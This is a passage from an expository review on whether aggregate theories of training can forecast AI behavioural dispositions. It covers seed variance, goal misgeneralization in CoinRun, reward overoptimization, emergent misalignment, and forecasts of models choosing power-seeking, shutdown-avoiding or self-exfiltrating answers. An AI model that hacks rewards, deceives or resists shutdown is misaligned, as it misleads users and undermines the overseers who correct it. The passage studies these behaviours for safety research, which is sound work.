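If the vectors have $d$ components, training finds the $d$ strongest eigenvectors of $M$ one at a time, strongest first. Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified models and Word2Vec on Wikipedia. The simplified models closely matched Word2Vec, and each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) used similar statistics to explain why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

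Language models represent the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from a symmetry in the text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves. The two strongest have a period of one year, so on these two axes month $m$ has coordinates proportional to

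$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

and the twelve months lie on a circle. Years in history do not repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. The full shapes require one fitted number, the rate at which co-occurrence fades with distance in time. They agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models.

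The circle remained even when the researchers deleted all the counts for pairs of months. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" goes with December, "beach" with August), and how often they occur with each month is enough to put the months in order. A theory based only on how often months occur with each other would have wrongly predicted that the circle would disappear.

Unlike the theory of scaling exponents, these theories are sensitive to meaning. If "safe" and "dangerous" were swapped throughout the training text, their predicted vectors would swap too. But a word's vector doesn't determine what a model will do with it. The derivation also covers only models that give each word one fixed vector. In a language model, the representation of "May" changes when the context shows that it means the month, and Karkada and colleagues don't explain this.

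### Could this work for language models trained by reward?

Each of the three theories combines statistics of the data with a simple bias in what the network can learn or learns first. The kernel theory uses variances and a decomposition of the target, with a fixed measure of similarity. The diffusion theory uses patches and locality, and the word theory uses co-occurrence counts and a preference for the strongest eigenvectors. Developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning, where both the statistics and the bias are much harder to obtain.

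In the first stage, training on text, a developer has all the data and can count anything in it, but it is hard to know what to count. Simon and colleagues, in their case for learning mechanics, concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization" even though we can inspect every training sample. Co-occurrence counts explain why models represent the months in a circle, but nobody has shown that any comparable statistic determines whether a model will deceive its users.

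In reinforcement learning, much of the data does not exist when training starts. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, which changes what it writes next. If a model tries flattery early on and is rewarded for it, later training will contain more flattery. A theory would have to predict the data and the model together, but all three take the data as given.

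The bias is just as hard to find. Transformers rely on attention, which lowered the diffusion theory's accuracy. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and what the model learns first will depend on what it already represents. This rules out the small or random starting weights that simplify the other theories.

One possible way around this is to measure the bias instead of deriving it. A researcher could compute the neural tangent kernel of the trained language model, which measures how much a training step on one prompt would change the answer to another. If further training barely altered the model's features, the kernel regression formula would predict the effect of that training, even on prompts unlike those in the training set. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset would be the natural place to try this, since the data are known beforehand.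 The insecure-code experiments would be a demanding test, because the formula would have to predict different results for two datasets that contain the same code and differ only in what the user asks for.

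## Networks with the same loss and different behaviour

Networks with the same loss can behave differently, so a theory that predicts the loss may not predict behaviour. Researchers can test this by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The copies usually agree on data like the training data, but sometimes follow entirely different rules on other data.

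### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer. On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer for 93.1% of the pairs on average.

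A model can do well on such data with a shortcut, which is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only words from the first. The shortcut fails when the second sentence swaps subject and object, since a doctor may visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies differed mostly on sentences that reuse words in a misleading order, and were reasonably consistent on the other five of the test's six categories.

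Some differences between runs are only sampling noise, because a finite test set suits one copy better than another by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates this effect from 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on another task. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error was 0.80 points on the test set but 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. Noise of this size could account for much of the 1.2-point spread on ordinary sentence pairs, but it can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

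The shape of the loss, unlike its final value, distinguished the copies that used the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues found that these copies and the ones that generalized better lay in separate basins. Within a basin, one can move from one network's weights to another's without the loss rising much. This result is encouraging for aggregate theory, but the measurement can only be made by comparing networks that have already been trained.

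### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new data from the training source. The developer cannot tell these networks apart by testing them on such data, so which one they get may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

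D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One network learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis, so a network that used them had a lower loss, and a second network trained the same way should have the same fault. A theory of the loss might predict this fault. When a problem is underspecified, the good and bad rules have the same loss, and a second run may learn a different rule.

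D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by varying choices that leave ordinary test performance unchanged, then running stress tests, which probe behaviour on specially chosen inputs. They found underspecification in every application they examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

### Two rules for forming a question

"The dog will run" becomes a question when "will" moves to the front. A learner could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules work here, but for "the dog that can bark will run", moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "can the dog that bark will run?"

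In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small Transformers on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where only the main-clause rule works. A network that learned the main-clause rule scores 100% on this test, and one that learned the first-verb rule scores 0%. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

The training data also included a second task, copying statements, and the type of statement largely determined which rule the networks learned. Some statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the barking dog, and others had clauses only at the end. With no middle clauses in the data, none of the networks trained from 50 seeds learned the main-clause rule. When every copied statement had a middle clause, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

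With mixtures of the two types, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled at 0% and others at 100%. Many kept swinging between the rules during training, while their training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable.

The networks' behaviour also depended on the variety of sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five structures, the networks memorized the statements and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on a rule. Two summary statistics of the data, the share of middle clauses and the number of structures, predicted much of the networks' behaviour off-distribution. But these networks had a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks.

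### Abilities that only some runs acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that random seeds also explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that make scores hard to forecast. They trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The share of runs in the high cluster rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once that cluster became the larger one.

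Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the share of successful runs rises from 40% at the smaller model size to 60% at the larger. The average score then rises from 39% to 56%. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a rise from 5% to 90%, no change, or a fall. Forecasting the score of a larger model would require both the probability of success and the typical score of a successful run.

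The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the split was not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. They also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of published Qwen2.5 language models to random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, using 80 seeds per mixture. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, runs of the 500-million-weight model either scored close to zero, because they failed to answer in the required format, or reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The split therefore mainly reflected whether a run had learned the format. The 1.5-billion-weight model showed no such split at 10%.

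Larger models do not always behave more consistently across seeds. On the question-forming task, three-layer networks clustered around 70% and followed neither rule systematically. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The extra layers let the networks apply a rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule they applied. The training loss across 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster.

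### The agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to create a real case of the problem with the maze agent and the red doors. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin.

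Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities off-distribution but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The training method also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, with no visible difference whether or not a coin was there. So the agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, the agent moving right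 and the critic valuing positions near the wall.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, in which the agent kept learning on the changed levels without any reward there.

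In another task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The agents misgeneralized consistently across seeds, whereas the results for BERT and the question-forming networks varied. Moving right was evidently much easier to learn than finding the coin. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Because the behaviour is this regular, a theory could in principle predict the agent's goal, but it would need more information than the training reward.

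### Agreement across widths and seeds

The best evidence that separately trained networks end up alike comes from networks of different widths. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models under μP and compared their losses and their outputs on individual test examples. As the networks became wider, their internal representations and their outputs on the same example converged.

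The width needed to match much wider networks depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, networks of width 128 essentially matched them for a full pass through the five million images. The width needed was about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for Wikipedia text, which is still within the range of real language models.

The variation between networks with different initial weights shrank in proportion to one over the width, so the random seed should matter less in very wide networks. If this also held on inputs unlike the training data, a developer could study a narrower model to learn how a large one tends to behave, much as engineers use narrower models to choose learning rates for large ones.

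However, Vyas and colleagues tested their networks on data like the training data, and the copies of BERT had also agreed on such data. On ImageNet and text, narrower networks became less like wider ones during training. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the variation between seeds but did not reproduce a wide network, so the narrow ones also had a systematic error. When the networks saw the same images repeatedly, their performance on new images converged, but their performance on the repeated images did not, even at the largest widths tested. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset.

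Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined how the random seed affects ordinary language-model training. They collected 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same large body of English text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in loss.

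Models with similar accuracy did not always give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If two models each choose all four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

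Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, which is closer to a disposition than accuracy is. The models developed a strong preference for male words at a similar point in training, around the time they learned grammatical gender. The bias scores varied widely, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between models. The study is therefore good evidence that average performance is stable, but little evidence either way about dispositions.

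### Do representations converge?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable, even if one trains on images and another on text. If so, one theoretical description might cover many models. But the evidence depends on the measure of similarity.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured the similarity of networks by the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the $k$ inputs with the closest representations in each network, then counted how many appeared in both lists. Other measures compare all the distances or correlations between inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with neighbour overlap.

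In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that size alone can make unrelated networks look similar. For similarity measures based on all correlations, the score that two independent representations get by chance grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs. For the overlap between sets of $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs, the chance score is only $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Depth can also inflate similarity, because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

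To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other, and recomputed the best match many times. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. With this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for the global measures. Neighbour overlap between image and text models remained, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

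*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas the global measures depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that finds the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that both models share, regardless of their lengths. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with model capacity. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the trend flattened at both scales.

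Large models seem to agree on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 300. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis, in its idealized form, implies that the distances agree as well.

Networks whose representations converged perfectly could still behave differently. Two agents could represent the coin and the end of the level in exactly the same way, yet one could go to the coin while the other ran past it. The copies of BERT started with identical pretrained weights but came to rely on the shortcut to very different degrees.

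### A race between two rules

A small model of the red doors shows what a theory could predict when two rules fit the training data equally well. With $r$ marking red objects and $d$ marking doors, as before, suppose the network's output is

$$f = s_r\, a^3\, r + s_d\, b^3\, d$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ start small and positive, and the cubes stand for three layers. The constants $s_r$ and $s_d$ are the strengths with which the input conveys colour and shape. Training uses only red doors, with a correct output of 1 and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f)^2$, so it fixes only the sum of the two terms. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

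$$\frac{da}{dt} = 3 s_r\, a^2 (1 - f), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 3 s_d\, b^2 (1 - f)$$

A larger weight grows faster, so an early lead widens. One can calculate by how much, because $1/(s_r a)$ and $1/(s_d b)$ both fall at the rate $3(1-f)$, so their difference stays constant.

Let both strengths be 1, and let $a$ start at 0.011 and $b$ at 0.010, so that $1/b - 1/a$ is about 9.1. Training ends when $a^3 + b^3 = 1$, which gives $a \approx 1$ and $b \approx 0.1$. The network scores a red object that is not a door at 0.999 and a blue door at 0.001. Swapping the two starting values reverses these scores, but the loss is the same at every step of training.

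A theory can still give the odds. If the starting weights are tiny, the cue with the larger product of strength and starting weight wins almost completely. Suppose both starting weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some tiny maximum, and colour is $\rho$ times as strong as shape, with $\rho \geq 1$. Then

$$P(\text{red wins}) = 1 - \frac{1}{2\rho}$$

The probability that red wins is 50% if colour and shape are equally strong and 90% if colour is five times as strong. The ratio of strengths $\rho$ determines the bias towards one feature, but it cannot be inferred from the loss. If shape were five times as strong instead, the loss curves would look the same on average, but the probability that red wins would be 10%.

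Adding units makes the favoured feature more likely to win. With $n$ independent copies of each weight, the copy with the largest product wins, and the probability becomes $1 - 1/(2\rho^n)$. If colour is 20% stronger than shape, red wins 58% of the time with one copy and 92% with ten. A strong bias or a wide network could thus make a disposition consistent across seeds, as in CoinRun, while a weak bias in a small network lets it vary from seed to seed.

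The scale of the starting weights, an aggregate quantity, also determines whether the network relies mostly on one rule or blends the two. If $a$ starts at 0.55 and $b$ at 0.50, their ratio is the same as before, but red ends up supplying only about 61% of the output. Simon and colleagues likewise report that changing this scale can lead real networks to different kinds of solution.

If 2% of the training objects are instead blue doors, also with a correct output of 1, a network that seeks red things gets them wrong, so the two rules no longer have the same loss. The remaining error keeps increasing $b$, at about a fiftieth of the original rate, and given enough time the door rule replaces the red rule whichever weight was larger at the start. This may be why a small number of changed levels was enough to help the CoinRun agent. The extra statements in the question-forming experiments worked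 differently. They never showed which rule was right for questions, so they must have changed the relative strengths of the rules. The toy model is too simple for the cheese maze, where the agent could fit the changed levels partly by combining location with other cues.

For a real network, someone would have to find the equivalent of $\rho$. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn goals that depend on simpler features or give more frequent rewards, but they do not give a way to calculate the odds. One could instead estimate the odds by training many small networks, as Zhao and colleagues did, and extrapolate to larger ones. This might work where the share of successful runs changes gradually with size. But a developer usually trains only one large model, and if one run in ten behaves differently, the final loss won't show whether that model is one of them.

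## Attempts to find quantitative laws for behavioural dispositions

A model's loss does not determine how it behaves, so some researchers measure behaviour directly and look for curves they can extrapolate, as others did with loss. They have studied how behaviour changes with the amount of optimization, the number of prompts a model receives, model size and training data.

### Reward overoptimization

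People can't grade every answer that a language model writes during reinforcement learning, so developers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and beyond some point the answers get worse as their proxy scores rise, a form of reward hacking called reward overoptimization.

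Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the humans. It labelled the data for training smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers then tracked the gold score while they optimized the proxy score.

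The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Let $d$ be its square root. The average gold score, counted from its starting value, followed

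$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

With the invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gain $R$ is 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 when $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 5$, and falls to zero at $d = 10$.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was $R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The coefficient $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The researchers could therefore also predict the peak score for reward models of different sizes.

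Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found it accurate. They call this "a true advance prediction". The extrapolation is much smaller in $d$ than in $n$, because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. It rises from about 2.4 for 1,000 answers to 3.2 for 60,000, and would reach 5 only with some 200 billion answers.

The constants have a rough interpretation. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for gold score and for noise, so the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must go wrong on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths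 the data do not include. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures of this kind.

$\beta$ measures something off-distribution, which makes it more relevant to dispositions than most of the constants in earlier sections. But it comes from running the optimization and fitting the curve, and it does not show which flaw in the proxy the model exploits. A model that exploits the proxy with long answers could follow the same curve as one that uses flattery. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

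Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with three such methods. Their models had 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights and summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for the formula's exact form is weak. The researchers also found a possible flaw in the learned preferences, which followed the length of an answer more closely in smaller models. They suggest that models with little capacity extrapolate from the simplest features.

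### Calculating the value of more preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat the task as picking a winner from many answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two things limit the gain:

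- The best of $n$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and picking it costs a KL divergence of about $\log n$. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. Even a perfect ranking of those answers gives a gain of only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$.

Leaving out a factor for how many answers are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most about

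$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log 2M\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit. The benefit of more data grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log 2M}$ by about 37%, from 2.7 to 3.6.

The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted, explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were clean and 95–96% when they were noisy. Replacing $\sqrt{\log M}$ with $\log M$ gave almost the same accuracy, and slightly better accuracy for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Curves in $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fit much worse. The experiment confirms that the gain grows slowly with $M$, but it hardly distinguishes the derived formula from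 one in $\log M$.

The derivation explains why the gain levels off, but not why the gold score then falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so optimizing it harder never lowers the true reward. The decline, which matters more for safety, comes from proxies worse than that estimate. The theory also doesn't take into account what the answers contain.

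### Behaviours too rare to see in testing

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 prompts will probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, yet users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from small samples. They start with a prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses can have a small positive $p$. One can measure $p$ by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

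The method relies on extreme-value theory, which does for the largest of many random numbers what the central limit theorem does for their sum. For a wide range of distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score $-\log(-\log p)$ and assume that the tail of these scores has the Gumbel shape, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds then rises in proportion to $\log n$. If $p_n$ is the corresponding elicitation probability, this means

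$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval used almost the same formula, with compute in place of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in a thousand. The number of zeros has halved, and the formula halves it again with every further factor of ten:

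| Number of prompts | $-\log_{10} p_n$ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.75 | 18% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 prompts for each, asking how to make it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

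They also tested the method on dispositions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer, such as to act as a health assistant) and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Its advantage was modest in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. There the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

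This is the only method in this section aimed at the rare actions that an average-case theory ignores. It makes predictions about prompts it has not used, but only for a model that already exists. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it extrapolates only to more prompts of the same kind. The assumption fails when someone is trying to break the model, because they will change tactics.

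### How dispositions change with model size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much corrective effort it takes to hold a model to a fixed safety target as it grows. The proposed law is

$$B = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $B$ is the effort, $N$ stands for the model's capability (in practice its size), and $a$ and $\alpha$ differ between risks. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In published data on text classifiers, the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as $N^{0.60}$, so a model ten times larger needed four times as much.

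In Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Canale measured an exponent of $-0.05$ for truthfulness and 0.48 for stated dispositions. The exponent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 0.89, too uncertain to tell whether it is below 1. Dispositions evidently don't all follow one law. The slopes for truthfulness and stated dispositions rose towards 1 near the largest models, so the overall exponents may be too optimistic for larger models. Canale preregistered the studies, which guards against choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but measured the exponents rather than predicting them.

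Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's errors are consistent. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a confused one should fail differently. They sample many answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

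Splitting error into bias and variance can distinguish models that have the same error rate and average loss. For example, two models might both be wrong 30% of the time on ten questions, with each answer scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Model A always fails the same three questions. Its answers never vary, so its incoherence is 0. Model B has a 30% chance of failing each question. Its average score on each is 0.7, which gives a squared bias of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Variance makes up 70% of its error, so its incoherence is 70%.

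Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared among repeated answers to the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

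From this they forecast that very capable systems will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The forecast extrapolates from trends in much weaker models. Incoherence is also the inconsistent share of a model's errors, so consistent errors can become a smaller share and still do harm. A disposition is a stable tendency, so it would appear in the bias, but the size of the bias doesn't show which wrong goal the model is pursuing.

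### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave broadly, is the most direct challenge for a theory of dispositions. Betley and colleagues found it with insecure code, and other researchers have since produced it with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Quite different data can produce similar rates of misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. Models with the same rate can still misbehave in different ways, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares detailed profiles of such models.

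*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The severity of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. Models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

To treat this onset as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, a physicist would need an order parameter, a quantity that stays near zero before the change and becomes clearly positive after it. Tracking such a quantity during training could give a warning. Forecasting the onset would require calculating from the data and the settings when the quantity will leave zero, and a correlation with size is far from enough to do that.

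Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tackle the forecast itself. Given a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as deception, they predict whether training will significantly increase that failure mode. They measure each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions and compare the increase with the drift that harmless training causes. Their forecaster combines four numbers, all available before training:

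- how often the failure mode has emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure mode, according to language models that inspect the data and score it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any failure mode, which is the highest of those scores
- how often the model chooses the misaligned answer before training.

Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning such numbers into a probability, to results from 12 weaker models, then tested it on five stronger models and new datasets. Given a random case in which the failure mode emerged and another in which it didn't, the forecaster assigns the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and the best of the leading language models they asked directly scored 65%.

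The probabilities themselves are only moderately informative. Their mean squared error was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so someone who knew this and always forecast 22% would have had an error of 0.17.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to hyperparameter transfer. They gave a language model the results of the same fine-tuning on weaker models and asked it to forecast the result for the stronger one. Its forecasts were worse than those of the forecaster that read the dataset, which suggests that results from weaker models are less useful for forecasting than the dataset itself. The test doesn't rule out transfer for dispositions, because nobody had a rule for rescaling the weaker models' results.

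The regression relies almost entirely on one of the four numbers, the dataset's strongest push towards any failure mode. Because that number is the same for every failure mode, the forecaster seems better at predicting how badly a dataset will corrupt a model than what form the corruption will take. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and datasets of 1,000 examples. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove harmful examples from real training data, misalignment on their multiple-choice test usually fell, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

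### Directions inside the model

Some researchers use the model's internal activations instead of a reader's judgement of the data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, one can find it automatically from a description of the trait. The model produces answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

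$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Subtracting the vector $v$ from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait. A developer can also use $v$ before fine-tuning to forecast changes in the trait, by comparing the answers in the new dataset with those the model would give by itself. If the dataset's answers point further along $v$, training may strengthen the trait.

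Other work supports the idea that activations contain some advance information about behaviour after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. The model's answers before fine-tuning are less useful for prediction. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers before training did worse than chance when used alone.

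A persona vector falls between aggregate theory and mechanistic interpretability. It is partly an aggregate quantity, because it averages over many answers and does not require working out a circuit. But it is a direction inside one particular model, and researchers have to find it there and need a description of the trait before they can look for it.

### How much of a behaviour, and which behaviour

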